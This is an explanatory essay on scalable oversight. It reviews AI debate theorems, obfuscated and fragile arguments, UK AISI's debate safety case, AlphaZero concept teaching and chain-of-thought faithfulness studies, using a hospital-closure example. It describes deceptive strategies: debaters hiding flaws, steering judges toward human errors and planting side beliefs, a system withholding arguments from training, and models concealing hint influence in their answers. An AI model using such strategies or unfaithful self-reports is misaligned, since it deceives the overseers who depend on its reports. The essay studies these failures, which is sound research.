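If p is 99% and k is 3, a step goes wrong about once in a million times, and the 100-step chain is error-free 99.99% of the time. The chance of completing the full million steps without an error would be only about a third, but requiring a lead of four votes would raise it to 99%.

Voting makes results worse when most voters share a mistake. If only 40% of voters get a step right, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors on the puzzle were mostly independent, and they discarded overlong and badly formatted replies because these tended to come from muddled reasoning. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. They also included the winning strategy in every call, so the models only had to carry it out. In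 the maternity case, the hard step is thinking to ask about the gaps in the file numbers. If a thousand people all fail to think of it, they will vote unanimously for a flawed analysis. A long argument can also contain an error that no one can find, which is a separate problem for debate.

### Context lost between the pieces

Some mistakes arise because each person sees only a small part of the whole. Ought (2020) tested this with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the rest. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

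Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, which would make it a very cautious endorsement test. Starting from even odds, acceptance would raise the probability that a claim is true to 91%, while refusal would lower it to 38%. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and under another reasonable setting only 60% of accepted claims were true. Participants also disagreed widely when judging the same step, and the results do not show whether two levels were better than one.

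The errors show how short quotations can miss the meaning of a longer passage. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would have realised that the characters were immature adults, but the clues were scattered across it and no short quotation could correct the impression. Another review had a paragraph describing a decent woman who suffered one petty insult after another. The paragraph was warm about the film, but no single sentence in it showed this.

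Letters from mothers about the maternity unit might be like that paragraph. Someone who read two hundred of them might come to understand why women there felt safe, but if two hundred people each read one letter and summed it up in a line, they might report only that the unit has friendly staff and easy parking. Ought suggested deeper trees, and rebuttals that could include explanations as well as quotations, but had not yet tried either. Deeper trees would help with evidence that is merely spread out, but less with an impression that forms only when one person reads the letters together. A board that never received that impression could endorse the closure without knowing what it was giving up.

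## What a limited judge can verify: results from complexity theory

If a thousand people each check one piece of an argument, there are still a thousand pieces to check. A debate judge has far less to check because they follow only one path through the argument. Researchers can work out how much such a judge can verify by treating the judge and the debaters as algorithms and applying complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work problems take.

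### From direct judging to debate

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the question. If a task on n records takes n² steps, 100 records take 10,000 steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, 100 records take more than 10³⁰, which no computer could finish. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial. Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a rota puts any midwife on two shifts at once.
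- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a rota that suits forty midwives may mean trying an astronomical number of combinations, but checking a finished one is quick.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A good opening move does not settle this, because the player also needs an answer to every reply.

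Each class includes the one before it, and most researchers believe that each is strictly larger.

In the 2018 paper that proposed debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then answers yes or no. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class |
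|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One explanation | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An explanation and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

An AI could give the health board an explanation for closing the maternity unit, but it would be hard to prove in a single explanation that nothing short of closure would work. If a rival AI proposes an alternative, such as more night staff, the board doesn't have to search for one itself, and the first AI has to say what is wrong with the proposal.

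The proof that debate reaches PSPACE starts from the standard theorem that every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row, with a quick check at the end. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can get H to answer yes by choosing the right value at each turn, whatever Bob replies. If it is false, Bob can get H to answer no by replying correctly to each of her choices. With perfect play, the player defending the truth therefore wins.

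The theorem shows that for any PSPACE question, a mathematician can choose a limited judge who could settle it through debate, but it doesn't show that a health board is such a judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the limits on debate could come from the models and their training rather than from the judge.

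### Counting primes

Their example of a question too big for the judge is how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. In a small case, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob then chooses a half where her count is wrong, and she must split that half in the same way.

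| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 16 |

Alice now has to claim that 16 is prime. The judge, who has done four small additions, sees that 16 is 2 × 8, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, such as at 9 or 15, but two correct halves cannot add up to a wrong total, so Bob would always have had a false half to choose. A range of about a billion numbers needs only 30 splits.

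If Alice had truthfully said six, Bob would have had no false half to choose. He might have led the judge to 13, which is prime, and lost. But confirming that 13 is prime is almost no evidence about the total. The judge accepts six because Bob wanted to win and couldn't. A board that endorsed a closure after such a debate would likewise have checked one detail and relied on the rival to expose any error in the rest.

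That reliance is justified only if Bob can tell which half is wrong, and for a large range he might have to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can do this. In most later work, researchers try to do without that assumption.

### How much the judge has to read

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate in 2020. One debater can question copies of the other that don't remember earlier answers, which makes it hard to adjust a false story under questioning. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long.

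A simpler form of cross-examination reduces how much the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob chose, then three more bits to check it.

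The main theorem is that a judge can settle a problem with n-bit inputs by reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short hint allowed for each input length. The judge can't do much better, because any question that depends on every bit of its input requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Choosing at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

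For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, and the actual number depends on the size of the circuit the debaters are arguing about. With a trillion gates, the method above takes 43 bits. Nearly all of those bits only tell the judge where to look, so a board could read Bob's pointer in a moment and then spend a week on the step it pointed to.

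### Making honesty affordable

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power also hides a practical danger. If the honest side needs far more computing power than the dishonest side, real AI systems may learn that lying is rewarded. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the computation that honest play requires. In its model, an honest debater works in polynomial time and still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, the honest debater's work grows like T log T and the judge's like S log T. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the computation.

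They also covered people who don't always give the same answer. At each step where the argument needs a human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then draw a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick an answer. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge checks it by asking people the question repeatedly. The proof assumes that if each of these probabilities shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount.

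"Constant" here means only that the number of judgments doesn't grow with the argument. In the version of this protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples after a challenge, where d is 150K rounded up. Even if K is 1, that is about 20 million human answers to one question. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs of this kind, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

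The larger burden falls on the debaters, who must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. Debate was attractive partly because the debaters could skip writing out nearly all of the argument and expand only the part in dispute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

When debaters with limited power do skip ahead, they run into obfuscated arguments. Suppose the case for closing the maternity unit is a chain of 1,000 steps, one step is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. Bob has to choose a step to dispute, and if he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Alice wins 99.9% of such debates while defending a false conclusion. Bob may be able to tell that the argument contains a mistake, but the judge can't accept that claim alone as a winning reply, because Bob could make it against every long argument, including the sound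 ones.

Prime numbers provide a real example. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody has published an efficient way to find them when the number is the product of two large random primes. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the fast test and know that she is wrong, but Bob can't tell which interval contains a factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

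Their remedy, first published in 2025, gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each subclaim is, without having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person answers, and Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities turn out to be.

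Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and that each has a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so whichever step she picks, she can expect to show only that Bob's estimate was off by a tenth of a percentage point. She gets almost no reward for showing this, so making a false argument no longer benefits her.

But Bob can say the same about a chain of 1,000 correct steps. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. In a chain where every step is essential, ρ is the number of steps.

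The main theorem has two halves. Suppose Alice splits her claim through d levels, and each split is ρ-stable. If she can also answer every subclaim correctly, honest play earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for any strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average earnings to

P(Alice's answer is correct) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. This second half holds even for unstable arguments with unanswerable subclaims, so instability leads to wrong refusals rather than wrong endorsements. A further theorem applies if the stability and answerability conditions hold on nearly all questions and training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob plays his best response to Alice. She then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error the designers choose.

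Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice must split her claim into only a few pieces at a time. With ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is already about a billion. The guarantee against false answers holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. An early version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and repaired the error.

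### The cost of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the protocol with a simpler one that works question by question. Suppose Alice argues that a claim is true because most published studies support it, and she says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those she listed as favourable. Bob can therefore pick one of her favourable studies at random and have at least a 25% chance of catching her. Here ρ is 4. If she instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one misdescribed study would be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In the new protocol, Bob wins immediately if he shows that her argument is this sensitive.

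Otherwise the debate continues on the subclaim he picked, which Alice splits in turn. Over d levels, the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If there are three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and ρ is 4, the full tree ends in 970,299 questions. One debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 290 debates, each ending in one human judgment, catch it with 99% probability. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false. Following the protocol honestly is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

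Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers can do much better. If every split in a tree has sensitivity ρ or more, Bob and the judge together must look up a number of answers that grows like ρᵈ, including Bob's predictions of what a person would say. A chain of 1,000 essential steps requires about 1,000 answers, so debate does not reduce the number needed.

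Both groups think people should distrust a fragile argument built from imprecise human judgments anyway. That is sensible for many empirical claims. If the case for closure depends entirely on one choice of which women to compare, the board has good reason to hesitate. But some correct arguments are fragile. One wrong line can invalidate a mathematical proof, and the evidence may in fact be split 50 studies to 49.

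Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth. They show how a single untrusted AI can convince a judge if its argument's conclusion would hold even with a small fraction of the human answers wrong. The judge can then check a sample of those answers. Earlier work had ruled this out for arguments in which every human answer matters, because the judge would have to check them all.

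### What else the judge learns

All these theorems concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that many different arguments can lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose what else the judge comes to believe. In their example, an AI that has to show a bridge is unsafe could pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. In the maternity case, an AI could argue correctly for closure using only examples in which a midwife made a mistake. The board would vote correctly but form an unfair opinion of the midwives.

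They analyse a narrow version of this in the protocol where Alice states probabilities. She shifts each probability up or down by a tiny amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact that the judge isn't supposed to learn. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays close to what it would be without the shifts. Over T steps, the information about the hidden fact in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it levels off. They also propose a defence that lets Bob complain about a bias in one direction over many steps. Honest reporting then wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, while a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time.

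When d is 150, the largest undetected shift is about 0.0004, and Δ²T would approach one only after millions of steps, so this channel seems a minor threat. The choice between true examples is harder to dismiss, and a theorem about tilted probabilities covers very little of it.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The proofs represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. In the noisy version, it answers yes to a given question with a fixed probability, independently each time. Debate needs two AIs for its general results because it treats human judgment as a black box. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a limited judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof requires rewriting the whole problem as algebra, which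 nobody can do when the problem includes a person's judgment.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the oracle in the work on doubly-efficient debate and single-prover proofs is never wrong, because the proofs take its answers as the standard of correctness. This amounts to assuming the constitutive reading for small questions and deriving the answers to large questions from the answers to small ones. On the evidential reading, the theorems show only that a short debate gives the same answer as an enormous consultation in which people judged every small question.

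The prime-counting game shows the difference. Suppose almost everyone believes 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice says 26 and counts 91 as the extra one. Bob narrows the dispute to 91, the judge agrees with Alice, and she wins. If she had said 25, Bob could have won by insisting that 91 is prime. Through training, both AIs would learn to answer 26. The theorem still holds, because people would also get 26 if they judged every number one at a time.

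Even rare mistakes by human judges can decide many debates, because the debaters choose which small question a debate comes down to. If that question were picked at random, judges who are wrong about 1% of small questions would get 1% of debates wrong. But a debater who would otherwise lose has an incentive to steer toward that 1%, so the judges could be wrong much more often.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a repair that assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. With unlimited debaters, Alice wins only if her argument survives whatever he overrules. If Bob may overrule one number in 100, he can strike out 91 and defeat the false count, but he can also strike out 97, which is prime, and defeat the true count. As with stability,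 the protection requires giving up precise answers, though Alice could still defend the claim that there are at least 20 primes up to 100.

It is also unclear which questions the fraction should cover. People might be right about 99% of the questions they ordinarily face, while trained debaters ask them mostly strange ones from the remaining 1%. One reader objected that Bob could overrule every answer relevant to a particular dispute, since these would be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Another asked how anyone could measure ε where there are no correct answers to compare with. Someone suggested in reply that developers raise ε until the system stops being useful, then lower it a little. That would show how cautious developers can be while keeping the system useful, but not how often people are wrong.

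*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead treats the human as a fallible checker. Suppose an AI claims that a conference timetable meets all J requirements. A person can check one requirement at random, and if the timetable breaks any of them, the check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a violation. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, whatever the AI does. But each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often a check passes a false claim, and systematic error makes that limit hard to know.

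### The UK AI Security Institute's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It imagines an AI company using a debate-trained system for its own AI research, with one copy working in an offline datacentre. The developer must defend four claims:

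1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate that low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The complexity results bear mainly on the second claim, which UK AISI splits in two. One part is that debate gives nearly the same answers as the enormous consultation, which a proof could establish if the arguments are stable. The other is that the consultation would give mostly true answers. This depends on good human input, which UK AISI expects to be among the hardest parts to secure. Some truths may be recognisable only to someone who has seen many examples, with no step-by-step argument to support them. Some falsehoods may survive because an AI uses a word in different senses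 in different branches of the argument. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate drops both cross-examination and counterarguments. How to restore them without losing the method's advantages is an open problem on which UK AISI has invited research.

The first claim also goes beyond the theorems, which show that a good strategy exists, or what would happen at an equilibrium, but not that training will reach that strategy or equilibrium. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should centre on learning. UK AISI worries in particular that a system might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. It does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

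### Questions of value

The safety case deliberately excludes value judgments, probably because each of the mathematical protocols needs the argument to end in a question that a person can answer reliably, such as whether 16 is prime. For the maternity unit, a debate about complication rates might end with the question of whether one woman's file records a transfer.

The board must also decide how many longer journeys one prevented complication is worth. Suppose Alice says 200 and Bob says 50. Bob can ask whether the board would accept 200 longer journeys, but this only restates the original question with a number. Splitting the question by type of journey or complication produces more questions of the same kind, and a person's answers to them may conflict. Someone might accept a longer drive for each woman individually and still object to a town having nowhere to give birth. An oracle gives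 the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, however the debate reached the question, but people weighing values may answer differently depending on what they have just heard.

A defender of debate could reply that value questions don't need splitting, because the debaters could settle the facts and then ask the board directly. On the constitutive reading, the board's answer would be correct if it were suitably informed. This works when only one clearly stated trade-off remains. But values also affect which outcomes to count and which alternatives deserve attention, and the debaters choose which of these points the board sees. The board could rule on whether a forty-minute drive while in labour is acceptable without ever considering the closure as a whole. In their paper on query complexity, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number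 of judgments needed.

### Which premises the theorems support

The theorems most strongly support the premise that a judge who hears the reasons will endorse correct decisions and reject incorrect ones. They show that a limited judge can reach the right verdict on a decision far too complex to check directly, provided that people answer small questions correctly, or with noise of a known kind, and the debaters play well enough. If the debaters have realistic computing power, the argument must also be stable or fully written out.

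The results from complexity theory offer a substitute for the premise that an explainer can convey the reasons, but they do not prove it. In a debate, the judge receives almost none of the reasons and relies on an opponent's failure to refute them. That can justify a verdict, but the judge reaches it "after hearing the best available explanation" only in a weak sense.

The theorems assume that the AI can access the reasons for a correct decision. In prover-estimator debate, for example, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she might face. The theorems do not establish that an explanation leaves the judge's wider beliefs and values unchanged, and the work of Holland and colleagues is a reason to doubt that it does. Because the theorems represent human judgment as a single oracle, they also allow for no disagreement between judges beyond random variation. A theorem can give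 at most an error rate to someone deciding whether to act on an endorsed decision.

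## Correct decisions that cannot be explained to people

The argument for the endorsement criterion assumes that an explainer can convey the reasons for a correct decision to a judge, but sometimes nobody can. The reasons may be too long to follow, depend on concepts that people lack, or be statistical patterns that cannot be summarized. An AI may also be unable to report reasons that a person would easily understand.

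### Reasons that are too long

Chess endgame tablebases give the best move in every position with only a few pieces left on the board. The program that builds a tablebase starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. It marks the positions where White can force mate in one move, then in two, and continues until it finds no more.

According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest winning line takes 115 moves with five pieces on the board, 262 with six and 549 with seven. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many of the eight-piece positions, found a win that takes 584. In the 549-move line the kings move all over the board, and White's position looks no better after 400 moves than after 200. The full answer to why White makes a particular move is a tree of every defence and every reply. The short answer is that the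 program tried everything. That is a good reason to trust the program, but it doesn't explain any particular move, because the answer is the same for every move in the table.

Length is much less of an obstacle to verification. A position is a mate in 300 if White has a move after which Black can hold out for at most 299 more moves. A person can test such a claim by looking up a few dozen neighbouring positions in the table. If the table contains a false win, at least one entry must fail this test. A debate could therefore settle whether a move wins, and everyone involved could accept the verdict without understanding what White was doing.

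Decisions about hospitals could have the same structure. Suppose a health service asks an AI for the best arrangement of its maternity units, and the AI compares billions of arrangements and recommends one that closes a small unit. The women who use that unit ask why it has to close. The true answer may be only that every arrangement that keeps it open is worse somewhere else.

### Concepts that people lack

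AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, makes some moves that surprise even the best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the ideas behind these moves and tried to teach them to people (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activations. For a given position, they compared the activations z⁺ along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with the activations z⁻ along a line it rejected, and solved this problem:

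minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The constraint selects a direction v that is at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's components, keeps the direction simple. Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to a single position, so the researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest.

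Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles, but nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

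Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. It lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. Strong players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was new. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in general terms but conceded that their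 description might not capture it.

The experiment suggests that a judge can sometimes learn a missing concept, though through practice rather than by hearing an explanation. The players were among the best in the world and the concepts were selected for being teachable, but the players still missed more than half of the later puzzles. They might have endorsed more of AlphaZero's moves than they could find, since recognising a good move is easier than finding one. They admired the solutions, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also admire a bad move attributed to AlphaZero.

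### Patterns with no summary

Shah and colleagues discuss "inferences without succinct justification", in which an AI acts on correlations in a large dataset or on concepts it can learn from experience but that have no short description. They also describe AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as having an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any person's. They think amplified oversight should account for such reasons even when nobody can make them explicit, but they don't say how.

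Suppose the AI's case against the maternity unit depends on 4,000 weak signals in women's records, and the ten strongest together account for 3% of the prediction. If the AI told the board that the unit does badly with older mothers, the explanation would be clear but mostly false.

Dividing the work among many people would not help, because they could not judge the individual pieces. A midwife can say whether a file records a transfer, but not whether a particular blood pressure reading should raise the risk by 0.003% or 0.004%. The only useful check is whether the whole set of signals predicts what happens to the next few thousand women, and that is a test of the AI's accuracy.

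### Reasons that the AI cannot report

An AI may fail to report even a simple reason for its decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a language model explains an answer in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given. This computation may not use whatever produced the answer, and may instead construct a plausible story. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would have made otherwise.

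Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version, in which the experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question the model had answered differently. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

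*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither place. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases.

The exact rates depend on how researchers measure them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated method classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another classed 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair, because an explanation can be accurate and still incomplete. But if the chief executive had already said the unit should close and the AI left that out, the board would want to know.

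More capable models may be better at explaining their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found no link between good explanations and good judgment. It asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing, then revealed the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical accounts of its bias, but had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so a board would have little basis for judging how far to trust a particular model's account of itself.

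### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians have long argued about whether to accept a result that nobody can follow in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof in the usual sense. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it and check every step. Nobody could do that here, so Tymoczko argued that people who accepted the theorem were relying partly on a kind of experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) approach the dispute through Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and think some of its supposed problems can be dissolved.

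Proof checkers have since removed most of the worry about mistakes. Programs such as Coq and Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the part of the program that applies the rules is small enough for experts to examine. Mathematicians have rewritten the four-colour proof for Coq. People who write a formal proof themselves often come to understand the argument better, because the checker rejects anything vague. When an AI writes the proof instead, they don't gain understanding this way.

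In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project reported the next month that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer could check. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Dana Moshkovitz probably understood this proof as well as anyone. She had studied it with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks she was lecturing on it. The best available explanation of a result can therefore improve quickly, but few people could do what Moshkovitz did, and there were hundreds of manuscripts.

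STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to check separately whether authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, an author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The organisers also limited each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

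A conference can reasonably reject a correct theorem that its authors can't explain, since people attend partly to learn from each other. A health board has less excuse for rejecting a closure it doesn't understand, because its job is to look after women and babies, and that closure may be the one that prevents the most harm.

### A proof checker for value judgments

The board could accept such a closure more easily if value judgments could be checked the way Lean checks proofs. But a proof checker needs an exact statement to prove and agreed rules for proving it. People also have to read the statement to check that it means what they intended, because a proof of the wrong statement wouldn't help them.

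The board could write part of its decision this way, for example by resolving to close a unit if this prevents at least one serious complication for every fifty longer journeys. A program could then use the data to check whether a plan satisfies the rule, but not whether fifty is the right number or whether the rule should have treated women without cars differently.

One substitute is to compare a new judgment with the judge's earlier ones. If the board closed another unit when that meant eighty longer journeys for each complication avoided, its refusal to close this one at fifty needs some justification. This comparison would catch some mistakes, but the board could restore consistency by changing either judgment, and people can be consistently wrong.

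An AI could instead predict what the board would conclude after long reflection. On the constitutive reading, such a predictor would be close to a true checker. But testing it would require comparing its predictions with verdicts that people had actually reached by reflecting, and no such verdicts exist for decisions that nobody can understand.

### Incorrect or unverified

If the constitutive reading uses the endorsement criterion's conditions, a decision is incorrect when nobody would endorse it after the best available explanation. This is absurd for chess, where a tablebase move wins whether or not anyone understands why. It is more plausible for decisions about values. If no explanation could ever persuade the people affected that a trade-off was worth making, it would be strange to insist that it was good for them.

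A defender could appeal to hypothetical endorsement instead. Many decisions that cannot be explained today could then count as correct, but no one could carry out the test.

On the evidential reading, a decision that can't be explained to people is unverified. If 70% of the AI recommendations that a board can't understand are correct, and the board refuses them all, then 70% of those refusals are wrong. The board's failure to understand a recommendation would be evidence against it only if incorrect decisions were harder to explain than correct ones.

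### Refusal, track records and legibility

The board could still have a policy of refusing unexplained recommendations. Suppose a correct closure prevents ten serious complications a year and an incorrect one causes twenty. If the AI's unexplained recommendations are correct 80% of the time, following each one prevents a net average of four complications a year, and a board that always refuses loses that benefit. If they are correct less than two-thirds of the time, refusing is better.

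The board needs a track record to know which side of that line it is on. If an AI has made n decisions of one kind and all of them turned out well, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing an error rate below 1% would take about 300 decisions without a failure. AlphaZero could play that many games in a short time, but a health service may close only a few units in a decade, and nobody sees what would have happened if they had stayed open. Good results on routine decisions may also be weak evidence of how the AI will do on unusual ones. Relying on the record also leaves people with less to contest, since a woman who objects to the closure has no reasoning to check for mistakes.

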